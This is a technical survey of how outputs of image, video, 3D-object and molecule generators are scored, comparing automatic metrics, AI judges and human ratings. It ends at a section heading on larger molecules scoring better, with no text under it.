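CLIPScore measures how well an image matches its prompt. CLIP turns the image and the text into two vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, which is higher when they point in similar directions. CLIPScore needs no real images for comparison, but it does badly when word order matters. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) describes how CLIP can confuse a horse eating grass with grass eating a horse. On Winoground, a test that requires matching two similar captions to two images in both directions, CLIPScore succeeded on 7.8% of items, compared with 16.7% for guessing and 85.5% for people.

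A high CLIPScore doesn't guarantee a good match either. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* found that images from two generators scored higher than real photographs did with their own captions, although people rated the photographs as the better match. Combining CLIPScore with FID didn't help in *Evaluating Text-to-Image and Text-to-Video Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance* (2025), which tuned a weighted sum of the two on one dataset and tested it on HPD v2. The sum's rank accuracy there was 30%, lower than that of either measure alone.

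### One prompt, two ways of checking it

Object detectors can check specific requirements. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) is a test of 553 short prompts built around an object detector. The prompts cover six tasks: one object, two objects, counting, colours, positions, and two objects with different colours. GenEval's counting prompts stop at four, but the same procedure would work for "five cars on the street", a prompt from the older set DrawBench.

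The detector draws a box around each car and gives the box a confidence score. For most tasks, GenEval keeps boxes that score above 0.3. For counting it uses 0.9, because the detector tends to draw too many boxes when an image contains several objects of the same kind. Suppose an image shows five cars, with scores of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and, for one half hidden by a tree, 0.82. GenEval counts four cars, and the image fails. The lower threshold would include the fifth car, but it might also include a second box around one of the others. The detector can recognize 80 kinds of object, and a street isn't one of them, so an image of five cars in a field would pass.

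If a prompt asks for red cars, GenEval cuts out each car, replaces its background with grey, and uses CLIP to pick the most likely colour. It checks positions by comparing the centres of the objects' bounding boxes. An image passes only if it meets every requirement, and the final score is the average of the six task scores.

On images from 2023, GenEval agreed with annotators 83% of the time, while annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. CLIPScore agreed with annotators 80% of the time when Ghosh and colleagues chose the best pass mark for each task, but its agreement on counting was 22 points lower than GenEval's.

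VQAScore, which Lin and colleagues introduced, replaces the detector with a model that answers questions about images. The program puts the prompt into a template, which gives: Does this figure show "five cars on the street"? Please answer yes or no. The score is the probability that the model assigns to "Yes":

$$\text{VQAScore}=P(\text{"Yes"}\mid \text{image},\ \text{question})$$

This covers the street as well as the cars, and a half-hidden car doesn't necessarily cause a failure. But a developer can't tell from a score of 0.4 whether the model found too few cars or no street.

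Soft-TIFA, the scoring method for GenEval 2, uses a separate question to check each object, attribute, number and relation in the prompt. Kamath and colleagues call these elements atoms. "Five cars on the street" has four atoms: the number, the cars, the relation "on" and the street. Suppose an image shows four cars on a street, and the probabilities of the right answers are 0.99 for cars, 0.98 for the street, 0.95 for "on" and 0.01 for five. The arithmetic mean is 0.73, which is close to the share of correct atoms. The geometric mean, which is meant to reflect whether the image matches the whole prompt, is 0.31.

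Anyone counting the cars would give that image zero, so the geometric mean is too high. It averaged 44.6 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, although people found only 31.0% of the images fully correct. It's better for ranking images than for estimating how many are right. When Kamath and colleagues compared a fully correct image with an incorrect one, the correct image scored higher 94.5% of the time with the geometric mean and 92.4% of the time with VQAScore, using the same question-answering model.

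### Benchmark drift

GenEval's detector has stayed the same since 2023 while generators have changed. To test whether it still works, Kamath and colleagues collected 23,226 human judgements on images by eight generators, with three people judging each image. The table shows the percentage of images that passed, using the original short prompts for seven of the eight generators.

| Generator | Passed by GenEval | Passed by people |
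|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

The gap between GenEval's scores and human judgments grows from about 2 points for the oldest generator to 17.7 for Gemini. This loss of agreement with people as generators change is called benchmark drift. Because of it, GenEval ranks Gemini behind both Qwen-Image and Bagel, although people rank it first. The gap may also understate the number of mistakes, because an image that GenEval wrongly passes cancels out one that it wrongly fails.

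The detector was trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which dining tables usually appear from above, with chairs or people around them. When one of Bagel's images showed a table that looked different, the detector labelled it a bench. Better and more varied pictures can therefore lose points.

GenEval has also become too easy. With expanded prompts, people passed at least 94.8% of the images from each of the four newest generators, so even a perfect scorer would find little difference between them. GenEval 2 has harder prompts, such as one for seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants. Qwen-Image did best, but people found only 35.8% of its images fully correct even with expanded prompts.

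Scoring by question answering also becomes less accurate on newer generators. Kamath and colleagues computed VQAScore with three successive versions of Qwen's vision-language model, and each version agreed less with people on generators released after it. Soft-TIFA held up better, perhaps because simple questions depend less on an image's style, but it could decline in the same way over a longer period.

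*EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) describes a system that splits a prompt into requirements, checks each one, and edits or regenerates the image until all of them pass. The system scored 90% on GenEval, which failed 227 of its images. The language model GPT-5.5 judged 190 of these (84%) to be correct, and accepting all 190 would raise the score to about 98%.

That audit was also automatic, so some of the 190 may be mistakes by GPT-5.5. It covered only images that GenEval had failed, so it can't show how often GenEval passes a wrong one. Its result still broadly agrees with the human study. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) cites the human study as a reason not to treat a GenEval score below 95% as proof that a generator misunderstands prompts.

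### AI judges with written test points

Detectors and short questions are of little use for a prompt about a sad robot reading a letter to its smaller twin. For such prompts, *UniGenBench++* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an AI judge a list of written test points. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, decides whether each image meets each of its test points and explains why. The points cover ten areas, including style, actions, grammar, logical reasoning and written text. The benchmark has 600 prompts, each in English and Chinese and in a short and a long version.

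To check Gemini's decisions as the judge, five people independently decided 1,200 test points on images by ten generators. The majority's decisions and Gemini's put the generators in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.96). The largest difference was for FLUX.2-dev, which ranked fourth by the majority's decisions and sixth by Gemini's.

Gemini was much less reliable on single test points. It matched the annotators' majority judgment on 86% of them, while individual annotators matched the majority of the other four on about 95%. People judged 82.7% of the points to be met, so a program that always answered "yes" would be right nearly as often as Gemini. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

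The ranking is accurate because many of the mistakes cancel. Gemini wrongly failed 95 points and wrongly passed 73, which lowers the average score by only 1.8 percentage points. The generators were also far apart, with human scores from 60.8% to 94.2%. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an older judge, still reached a rank correlation of 0.90, although it matched people on just 76% of points, fewer than the program that always answers "yes". A high rank correlation over generators this different is therefore weak evidence that a judge can separate two close ones or show a developer what is wrong with a particular image.

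Gemini made most of its mistakes on points where people also disagreed. It was right on 90% of points about style and 80% of those about logical reasoning. Replacing Gemini with GPT-5.6 changed little. Accuracy was 87%, and the rank correlation was the same.

### Adding image quality

All these methods except FID mainly test whether an image matches its prompt, so a picture of five cars with melted wheels can pass. *DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a small model that writes two sets of questions. The first set comes from the prompt. For the second, the model lists the objects in the finished image and how they relate, then asks whether each object has a plausible shape, texture and structure. The model grades every answer from 1 to 5, and the final score gives equal weight to prompt match and image quality.

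A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, supplied the training examples, so training DynEval required no human ratings. The table shows rank correlations with human ratings of single images for three of the seven human-rated datasets that Marjit and colleagues used.

| Method | GenAI-Bench | GenEval images | RichHF-18K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| GenEval | – | 0.48 | – |
| VQAScore | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
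| GenEval 2's method | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| DynEval, larger version | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

DynEval had the highest correlation with human ratings on five of the seven datasets, but not on GenEval images or RichHF-18K. Even its better results leave much of the variation in those ratings unexplained. It has particular trouble with crowded images, where its questions overlap less with those of the larger model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap falls from 0.89 for images with up to five objects to 0.70 for those with 16 to 20.

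### Grading one output or comparing two

In *GenArena*, Li and colleagues gave one judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, pairs that people had already judged, and had it either grade each output alone or compare the two. Comparing raised its accuracy from 49.1% to 60.5% for generated images, from 58.3% to 83.7% on one set of edited images, and from 57.0% to 61.5% for video on VideoGen-RewardBench. But for a judge already trained to give scores, comparing lowered accuracy on the edited images from 75.0% to 73.3%.

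These results are stronger evidence for pairwise judging than its closer match to the LMArena ranking. That test covered only seven editing models, and GPT-4.1 gave the grades while Qwen3-VL-8B made the comparisons, so some of the difference could come from the judges.

The judge's instructions also affect its accuracy. When Li and colleagues allowed ties, the judge chose a tie for nearly 40% of the pairs where people had picked a winner, and its accuracy on those pairs was 54.9%. Forcing a choice raised accuracy to 83.9%. GenArena therefore shows each pair in both orders, forces a choice each time, and records a tie only if the two answers conflict.

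Comparing 14 generators in pairs takes 182 judgements per prompt (91 pairs, each judged in both orders), while grading them individually takes 14. A pairwise ranking also can't show how often the best generator makes mistakes, whereas a checklist can.

### Splitting video quality into parts

Lin and colleagues apply VQAScore to video by averaging it over sampled frames, which ignores the order of the frames. *VBench*, by Huang, He and colleagues (2023), instead splits video quality into 16 dimensions, each with its own prompts and measure. The main measures work as follows.

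| Dimension | Measure |
|---|---|
| Subject consistency | How similar each frame's features are to those of the first frame and the one before |
| Flicker | Pixel differences between neighbouring frames in scenes that should be still |
| Smoothness | How well a program can rebuild every second frame from those around it |
| Amount of motion | Estimated movement of pixels between frames |
| Visual quality | Scores from models trained on human ratings of images |
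| Objects, colours and positions | Recognition models applied to frames |
| Actions | A classifier of human actions |
| Style and overall match | Similarity between the text and the frames or the clip |

Among the first four measures, only the amount of motion penalises a frozen clip. A scrambled clip can also have a high average score. For example, cutting a 120-frame clip into six segments and shuffling them creates five abrupt jumps among 119 transitions. If a normal transition scores 0.98 and a jump scores 0.60, the average only falls from 0.98 to 0.96.

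People compared videos from four generators on each dimension, and each generator's share of wins closely matched the share that VBench's scores predicted. Four generators are too few for a strong test, since a random ranking would be exactly right one time in 24. The test also used generators from 2023, and the recognition models behind several measures can drift from human judgment on newer ones, as GenEval's detector did.

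*VBench-2.0*, by Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), keeps the separate scores but tests harder properties: human bodies, control over the scene, creativity, physics and common sense. It relies more on vision-language models that answer questions about the clip, and on specialised detectors for faults such as malformed bodies.

Physical plausibility needs its own tests, because a clip can be sharp, smooth and consistent but show a ball rolling uphill. For *VideoPhy*, Bansal, Lin and colleagues (2024) had people judge whether videos matched their captions and obeyed everyday physics. The best generator at the time did both in 39.6% of cases. In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) filmed real events, gave generators the beginning of each recording, and compared their continuations with the real ones on where, when and how much things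 moved. Generators that made realistic-looking video were not generally better at predicting what would happen.

Comparing a generated video with a recording of a real event avoids the need for a judge, but it can penalise a plausible alternative, because an event such as a stack of blocks falling can end in many ways. Motamed and colleagues therefore filmed every event twice and used the difference between the two takes to estimate how closely a perfect generator would match a recording.

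### Whether people prefer images that pass

Mun and colleagues' tests of EPIC give some direct evidence on whether people prefer images that meet more requirements. On GenEval 2, EPIC raised the prompt-level score of its underlying generator, FLUX.2 klein, from 34 to 71. But human raters saw images only for the 200 DrawBench prompts, where the gain was smaller. The score there rose from 65.3 to 77.6 on a checklist of 703 requirements, which a language model wrote without seeing EPIC's own list.

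Twenty-five volunteers compared the images without knowing which system had made them. With ties counted as half, they preferred EPIC's image 54.1% of the time for prompt match and 51.3% for visual quality. Neither result was significant after correction for multiple tests. EPIC's images scored lower on average than the plain generator's on two reward models, ImageReward (1.04 vs. 1.21) and HPSv3 (10.6 vs. 11.0).

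The small preference for prompt match is consistent with the checklist gain. If the checklist score were simply the share of correct images, and people chose the correct image whenever only one was correct, a checklist gain would add about half as many points to the win rate, so a gain of 12.3 points would raise it from 50% to about 56%. The volunteers' 54.1% has a margin of error of about 4 points, so they may have noticed most of the improvement. A slight loss of visual quality can cancel such a small increase in win rate.

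*GenAI-Bench* (2024) found a clearer benefit from selection. When VQAScore picked the best of nine images, people rated the chosen images as matching their prompts better. The ratings covered only prompt match, so people might still have preferred another of the nine.

A checklist is also a weaker guide to preference when few images fail it. In UniGenBench++, all ten leading generators analysed passed the same 46% of test points in every image they made, so those points can't explain why people prefer one of these generators to another. A checklist is a better guide when the prompt is strict. If the prompt asks for a diagram of a machine with exactly five gears, one missing gear can make an otherwise beautiful image useless.

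## Votes, rendered views and geometric checks for 3D objects

Most generated 3D objects are either meshes or Gaussian splats, and the format affects how an object looks to a rater. A mesh is a surface made of flat polygons, often with an image, called a texture, wrapped around it to give it colour. A Gaussian splat is a cloud of soft, coloured blobs that blend into a solid-looking object but have no definite surface. Animation and editing software mostly works with meshes.

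Suppose a rater compares two armchairs. Chair A has a detailed front and a hole in the back, while chair B is plain but complete. A wins if the rater sees only a picture of the front, but B may win if the rater can turn the chairs around. Removing the textures can change the result again, because A's fine stitching may exist only in the texture. Lighting also matters, because a mesh viewer usually lights the scene and leaves parts of the object in shadow, whereas a splat's colours are built in and look bright from every side.

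### What wins votes in 3D Arena

*3D Arena* (Ebert, 2025) describes a public voting site of the same name on the AI platform Hugging Face. The site compares generators that turn a picture into a 3D object, all using the same 100 pictures. A visitor sees two objects from unnamed generators, can rotate and enlarge both, and picks the better one. The site gives very little guidance on what "better" means. Visitors also see each object's polygon count and can switch to a wireframe view, which shows the edges of the polygons.

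The site opened in June 2024. By 30 May 2025, 8,096 users had cast 123,243 votes on 19 generators. The median user voted eight times, and only 3.7% voted more than 50 times.

Users have to log in to vote. A statistical test then flags anyone whose level of disagreement with the majority would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 times. It flagged 31 accounts, or 0.4%, but this doesn't show that everyone else voted carefully. If a typical user agrees with the majority on 70% of pairs, the chance of disagreeing on eight out of eight is about 1 in 15,000, so the test would miss a median user who voted against the majority every time. It could also flag an expert who always prefers well-arranged polygons to bright colours.

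The table shows the main rating gaps, with the share of votes that each gap implies under the Elo formula.

| Higher-rated side | Lower-rated side | Elo gap | Expected share of votes | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splats | Meshes | 17 | 52% | The generators |
| TRELLIS, splat version | TRELLIS, mesh version | 78 | 61% | The viewer and its lighting |
| Textured objects | Untextured objects | 144 | 70% | The generators |
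| InstantMesh | InstantMesh with rebuilt polygons | 262 | 82% | The amount of visible detail |

The 17-point lead of splats is weak evidence about the format. Only three splat generators took part, and they came first, second and sixteenth. Ebert weighted the generators by their number of votes, and LGM, in sixteenth place, had 61% of the splat votes. If every generator counts equally, the lead grows to more than 80 points.

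TRELLIS gives better evidence because the same generator produces both formats. Its splats score 78 points higher than its meshes, which Ebert attributes to the splats' bright, unlit colours. The site shows the two formats in separate viewers, so the votes can't distinguish the effect of the format from that of the lighting. Either way, the developers of a generator like TRELLIS could move up the ranking just by submitting splats.

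The effect of texture is larger but less certain, because the textured and untextured objects came from different generators. Hi3DGen, which makes no textures, had a rating of 1207, higher than those of several generators that do.

Ebert concludes that the votes reward presentation more than technical usefulness. Animators need clean topology, meaning polygons arranged so that the object bends properly, and users often say in informal discussions that they want it too. But users' votes favour splats, which are hard to animate, and textures, which can hide a poor surface. In the table's fourth comparison, InstantMesh's objects also received a lower rating after MeshAnything rebuilt them with fewer, better-arranged polygons (1016, compared with 1278 for the originals). Among the other mesh generators, polygon count had a correlation of only 0.147 with preference, which accounts for about 2%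 of the variation.

Ebert acknowledges that the evidence about what users say they want is anecdotal. The people who ask for clean topology may not be the people who vote, and a visitor who only wants something attractive on a screen is right to choose the bright splat. Ebert suggests a second vote in which people see only wireframes and polygon counts, which would give each generator a separate topology rating.

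### Separate questions about shape and texture

In *3DGen-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had annotators answer five questions about each pair of objects: which had the more plausible shape, the finer shape, the better texture, the better fit between texture and shape, and the better match to the prompt. Each object appeared in three rotating videos, which showed the textured object, its bare shape, and its surface normals (a colour-coded map of the direction each part of the surface faces).

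The dataset has 13,680 pairs from 19 generators, which worked from 510 text prompts and 510 pictures. The team hired 47 annotators and also collected 8,045 votes from the public. The annotators earned $6 an hour and about $4,700 in total, which comes to roughly 780 hours of work. They made almost 240,000 judgements, including scores for single objects, so each judgement took about 12 seconds on average, which is enough time to notice a second face on the back of a head but hardly enough to inspect a surface.

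The generators ranked differently depending on the question. Among text-to-3D generators, MVDream ranked first for texture and average rating, while Magic3D ranked first for shape plausibility but only fourth for texture. A single vote on textured objects might well have hidden Magic3D's advantage in shape.

*DreamReward* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents an older dataset of 25,304 pairs for 2,530 prompts. All the objects came from MVDream, so an evaluator can't learn from them how other generators fail. Annotators graded each object from 1 to 6 on match to the text, overall quality and consistency between views. The objects were ranked by their average grade, so a dog with two faces that got 6, 6 and 1 would rank above a decent dog that got 4 on all three.

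### How well evaluators match people

Ye and colleagues used their data to train Reward3D, a reward model that scores four views of an object together. It ranked five generators in the same order as people did, which a random ranking would do one time in 120. The image reward model ImageReward swapped two neighbouring pairs, for a rank correlation of 0.80. The team also replaced one view of an object with a wrong one, and Reward3D's score fell. They show only two such examples, but a model that scores each view alone could not detect the mismatch.

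In *GPT-4V(ision) is a Human-Aligned Evaluator for Text-to-3D Generation*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe GPTEval3D, which uses GPT-4V, a general AI model, as the judge. They gave GPT-4V pictures of two objects from four or nine sides, in colour and as surface normals, and told it to compare them on one criterion. They repeated each comparison with different layouts and numbers of views and combined the answers. The judge agreed with 20 graduate students 78.9% of the time. An aesthetics program and PickScore, which both scored colour views separately, agreed with the students 76.9% and 72.0% of the time.

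That comparison used only 234 pairs, so the margin of error is about five points and the judge's lead over the aesthetics program may be due to chance. The judge did much better than PickScore on whether a shape was plausible (82.6% against 72.1%) but slightly worse on fine detail in the shape. Wu and colleagues also warn that GPT-4V has position bias and that someone could design patterns to fool it.

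Zhang and colleagues trained two evaluators on their own data. 3DGen-Score is a small scoring model based on CLIP, and 3DGen-Eval is a vision-language model that also explains its choices. Both receive four colour views and four views of the surface normals. The table gives the average percentage agreement with the annotators over the five questions.

| Evaluator | Objects from text | Objects from pictures |
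|---|---|---|
| 3DGen-Score | 72.5 | 76.7 |
| 3DGen-Eval | 67.2 | 73.1 |
| GPTEval3D, on 40 objects | 67.7 | 67.0 |
| CLIP | 66.1 | 53.1 |
| PickScore | 64.5 | – |
| HPS v2.1 | 50.5 | – |

HPS v2.1, a later release of the image reward model HPS v2, seems to be guessing, but the way the team measured agreement may be to blame. They turned each pair of scores into a probability $p$ that the first object wins, and compared it with the human label $q$, which is 1 if people chose the first object and 0 if they chose the second:

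$$\text{agreement}=pq+(1-p)(1-q)$$

This agreement measure penalises an evaluator whose scores lie close together. If HPS v2.1 gives the better object 0.23 and the worse one 0.21, the Bradley-Terry formula gives $p = 0.505$. An evaluator that ranked every pair correctly by this margin would have an agreement of only 50.5%, although its pairwise accuracy would be 100%.

On 120 pairs from a separate dataset by Ye and colleagues, 3DGen-Score again did best, with 71.6%. But HPS v2.1 scored 67.5% and PickScore 50.5%, almost the reverse of their earlier scores, so neither set of scores is a reliable measure of how well image reward models judge 3D objects.

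*Gen3DEval* (2025) describes another trained judge, a vision-language model with 8.35 billion parameters. It learned from synthetic 3D objects and users' preferences, and it compares objects on appearance, texture and how well they match the text.

### Checking the shape itself

A program can also test whether an object's shape agrees with its own texture. *Eval3D* (Duggal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a generated plate of fried chicken and waffles. It looks right from one side, but as the plate turns, the maple syrup becomes a jar and the chicken merges with the waffles. The waffles' grid exists only in the texture, not in the surface underneath.

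In a game, the fault would show as soon as a lamp moved, because the waffle's painted shadows would not move with the light. A 3D printer builds only the shape, so it would produce waffles without a grid.

To find such faults, Eval3D computes the direction of the surface at every visible pixel in two ways. It takes one direction, $n_p$, from the 3D shape. For the other, $\hat n_p$, a depth-estimation model looks at the coloured picture and infers what the shape ought to be. The score is the share of the $N$ pixels at which the two directions differ by less than 23 degrees:

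$$\text{geometric consistency}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p}\mathbb{1}\big[\arccos(n_p\cdot\hat n_p)<23^\circ\big]$$

Suppose the waffle's real surface faces straight up everywhere, but in the picture it appears to have hollows with walls that slope at 45 degrees. Pixels on the painted walls fail, and the rest pass. If those walls cover 40% of the waffle, it scores 60%. The program can also mark the failed areas on the object.

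Two other checks compare views of the object from different sides. The semantic consistency check uses an image-recognition model to describe each surface point from several camera angles, and a point fails if its descriptions vary too much. The structural consistency check uses an image generator to predict the other views from one view. Given the front of a corgi, the generator should predict the back of the head for the rear view, so a second face on the back of the object lowers the score. Developers call this fault the Janus problem, after the two-faced Roman god.

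Duggal and colleagues compared these checks with expert annotations of objects from six generators on 160 prompts. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each evaluator made the same choice as the annotators.

| Evaluator | Shape fits texture | Aesthetics | Structure | Match to text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 43.6 | 62.0 | 64.0 | 74.1 |
| ImageReward | 44.3 | 75.4 | 63.7 | 79.5 |
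| GPT-4V judge | 46.9 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 72.8 |
| Eval3D | 83.0 | 87.4 | 69.2 | 88.7 |

ImageReward predicts fairly well which object people find attractive, but it is of little use for finding a shape that doesn't fit its texture. Eval3D's large lead in the first column is partly due to the question annotators were asked. They watched the textured object next to its surface normals and ranked how well the two matched, which is nearly what the formula computes. The 83.0% therefore shows that the check measures the intended fault, but not how much people care about it. On structure, Eval3D was only 0.3 points ahead of the GPT-4V judge.

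Generators that make good-looking objects can still do badly on these checks. The generator based on Gaussian splats came second of six for aesthetics but last for geometric consistency, with 67.9%. Magic3D had the highest geometric consistency, 94.1%, but scored well below MVDream on aesthetics. Duggal and colleagues suspect that some of the older generators score well on consistency because they make simpler, rounder shapes, which leave less room for a mismatch.

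The checks also miss some serious defects. All 120 cameras are 15 degrees above the horizontal, so no view shows a hole in the underside. Counting the polygons that share each edge would reveal the hole, because every edge in a closed mesh belongs to exactly two polygons. If one side of a cube is missing, four of its 12 edges belong to only one. This count doesn't require any images and finds holes anywhere on the object.

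A closed mesh that fits its texture may still be useless to an animator. An arm needs rings of polygons around the elbow, or the surface creases when the arm bends. The right arrangement depends on how the object will move, so it's harder to check with a formula than closure or texture fit. The most direct test is to bend the arm in animation software and look for creases.

### Rewards that see only pictures

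Image reward models are attractive for 3D work because far more people have compared images than 3D objects. *Preference Score Distillation* (Leng, Tu and colleagues, 2026) uses one to guide the creation of a 3D object without any 3D training data. The program renders the unfinished object from a random angle and makes two copies of the image with different noise. An image diffusion model estimates the clean image from each copy, and the reward model, usually HPS v2.1, selects the better estimate. The program then adjusts the object toward that estimate and repeats the process thousands of times from different angles.

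The reward model scores one picture at a time, so its score can reflect whether the colours are pleasant and whether a requested hat is present, but not whether two pictures show the same object. Leng and colleagues evaluate a finished object in the same way, by averaging the scores of 60 views, and *DreamDPO* (2025), an earlier method for preference alignment of 3D objects, averages ImageReward scores over 120. Neither average would change if every view showed a different dog, as long as each view kept its score.

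Averaging scores across views can favour a dog with two faces. If pictures of a dog's face score 1.0 and pictures of its back score 0.4, a normal dog that shows its face in half of the views averages 0.7, while a dog with a face on both sides averages 1.0. Leng and colleagues report that the Janus problem still occurs when they use Stable Diffusion 2.1, which generates one image at a time. Using MVDream, which generates several views together, makes the fault less likely, but that improvement comes from the generator, not the reward.

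On 200 prompts, Leng and colleagues' method had an average ImageReward score of 0.12, compared with −0.28 for DreamDPO using the same reward model. The two methods were almost equal when a vision-language model answered questions about the prompt, with 75.70% and 75.68% of answers correct. Image rewards can also disagree. In a test at higher resolution, a rival method, RichDreamer, had a higher ImageReward score than Leng and colleagues' method (0.02 against −0.40) but a slightly lower PickScore.

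That high-resolution version also shows that an image reward may have little to do with shape. The program first optimises the geometry for 15,000 steps and applies the preference reward only afterwards, while optimising the texture. Any gain from the reward must therefore come from the surface colours.

Leng and colleagues used Eval3D's checks to measure the shapes from their simpler, single-stage version and compare them with shapes from DreamReward, which trains objects against Reward3D.

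| Method | Reward | Geometric | Semantic | Structural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamReward | Reward3D, trained on 3D objects | 70.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| Preference Score Distillation | HPS v2.1, trained on images | 81.0 | 75.8 | 84.7 |

The image reward gave better shapes than Reward3D, even though Reward3D was trained on 3D objects and scores four views together. Leng and colleagues attribute this to the way DreamReward uses its reward to change pixels directly, which leaves artefacts. Because the two methods differ in both the reward and how they use it, the table can't show which reward model assesses shape better. It also has no row for MVDream without any reward, so the image reward may have improved the shapes or only damaged them less than Reward3D did.

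In a small study with 24 participants and 30 pairs of videos, people preferred the new method's objects to those from MVDream, DreamDPO and DreamReward. The participants rated 3D structure as well as appearance, but they saw only videos, so they could not turn the objects, remove the texture or look at the polygons.

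## Computed properties and chemists' choices for molecules

Molecules are even harder to judge by eye than 3D objects, so developers usually use software to choose the winner of each preference pair. They often test the trained generator with the same software, which makes it hard to tell whether a better score means a better drug candidate.

### How docking scores become preference pairs

Many drugs work by binding in a pocket, a hollow in a protein's surface, and changing what the protein does. Docking software tries different positions for a molecule in the pocket and estimates the binding energy in kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol). More negative values mean stronger binding. If the estimates were exact, a difference of 1.4 kcal/mol would mean binding about ten times as strong at room temperature.

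Research on aligned generators mostly uses the docking program AutoDock Vina and the dataset CrossDocked2020. The dataset's creators docked known molecules into pockets similar to their original ones. According to *A Systematic Evaluation of Molecule Generation Models for De Novo Drug Design* (2026), CrossDocked2020 has 22.5 million entries. PDBbind, a collection of protein structures with measured binding strengths, has 29,001. The usual test set has 100 proteins whose sequences are less than 30% identical to those used in training, so a generator can't succeed just by repeating molecules it saw for a nearly identical protein.

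Gu and colleagues trained their generator, AliDiff, on pairs of candidate molecules from CrossDocked2020, matching the strongest binder for each pocket with the weakest. Pairing the strongest with the second strongest improved the average Vina score less (−6.80 instead of −7.07).

Ordinary DPO treats a narrow win and a wide one alike, and keeps pushing the two molecules' probabilities apart. Gu and colleagues instead use the computed energies to set a target for each pair. In simplified form, their loss is

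$$-\pi\log\sigma(m)-(1-\pi)\log\sigma(-m),\qquad \pi=\sigma(r_w-r_l)$$

Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the rewards of the winner and the loser, and $m$ is the DPO margin, estimated from denoising errors. The loss is lowest when $m=r_w-r_l$. If the reward is the binding energy with its sign reversed, the target $\pi$ for molecules with energies of −8.1 and −8.0 is 52.5%, so training should barely separate them. For energies of −10 and −6, the target is 98%.

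In *Decomposed Direct Preference Optimization for Structure-Based Drug Design*, Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had the generator produce ten candidate molecules for each training protein. Their method, DecompDPO, ranks the candidates by the sum of three scores: the Vina energy divided by −12, a drug-likeness score called QED, and an estimate of how easy the molecule is to make. Pairing the best and worst candidates for each protein gave 63,092 pairs.

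A label on a whole molecule, like one on a whole image, doesn't show which parts are good. Cheng and colleagues therefore divide each molecule into a central scaffold and the arms attached to it. The docking energies of these pieces add up to roughly that of the whole molecule. In one example, the pieces have energies of −1.38, −1.85 and −2.86, which sum to −6.09, compared with −6.08 for the whole molecule. Training can therefore favour the better arm even when it belongs to the losing molecule. Drug-likeness and ease of synthesis don't add up in this way, so their labels still apply to whole molecules.

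DrugFlow, the generator from *Multi-domain Distribution Learning for De Novo Drug Design*, also learns from pairs of its own molecules. Its developers require the winner of each pair to lead by a minimum margin, such as 0.1 in drug-likeness. They made separate sets of pairs for drug-likeness, ease of synthesis, docking energy per atom, and passing filters for problematic chemical groups. In a fifth set, the winner was better on all four.

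### What the training achieved

Gu and colleagues trained AliDiff from a generator called IPDiff, and Cheng and colleagues trained DecompDPO from an improved version of another generator, DecompDiff. The table gives the averages that Cheng and colleagues report for molecules made for the 100 test proteins.

| Molecules | Energy as generated | Energy after re-docking | Drug-likeness | Ease of synthesis | Atoms | Success rate |
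|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known ligands | −6.36 | −7.45 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 22.8 | 25.0% |
| IPDiff | −6.42 | −8.57 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 24.1 | 17.7% |
| AliDiff | −7.07 | −8.90 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 24.4 | 12.3% |
| DecompDiff, improved | −5.96 | −8.88 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 29.4 | 28.0% |
| DecompDPO | −6.13 | −9.60 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 31.6 | 43.9% |

"Known ligands" are the molecules that the dataset lists for the test proteins. The first energy is for the molecule in the position the generator gave it, and the second is for the best position Vina can find. A molecule counts as a success if its re-docked energy is below −8.18, its drug-likeness is above 0.25 and its ease of synthesis is above 0.59.

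In the poses the models generated, AliDiff's molecules had a Vina energy 0.65 kcal/mol better than IPDiff's, which would mean binding about three times as strong if Vina were exact. After re-docking, the gain was 0.33, so about half of the improvement came from placing molecules better in the pocket, which re-docking with Vina could have done anyway. When Gu and colleagues used ordinary DPO, the re-docked energy was −8.58, almost the same as IPDiff's −8.57, so the gain in the molecules themselves depended on taking the size of the energy differences into account.

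AliDiff's success rate fell below IPDiff's because its molecules became harder to make. Gu and colleagues consider this loss small compared with the gain in binding strength, since drug developers mostly use scores other than binding as rough filters. When they added ease of synthesis to the reward, the synthesis score rose from 0.57 to 0.60, and the binding energy of the molecules as generated weakened only from −7.07 to −6.87.

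DecompDPO's success rate rose from 28.0% to 43.9%. Labelling whole molecules gave only 35.5%, so labelling the pieces separately helped. However, the success rate is based on three scores that are nearly the same as those used in training. Cheng and colleagues also saved several versions of the model during training and chose one by its success rate on the test proteins, which biases the reported figure somewhat upward.

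Both base generators had better docking energies than the known ligands before preference training. The known ligands may be unusually easy to outscore, since Cheng and colleagues note that binding in this dataset is only moderate. But generators that only imitate a dataset should not normally produce much stronger binders than the dataset contains, so some of the advantage probably comes from weaknesses in the docking score.

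### Larger molecules get better scores

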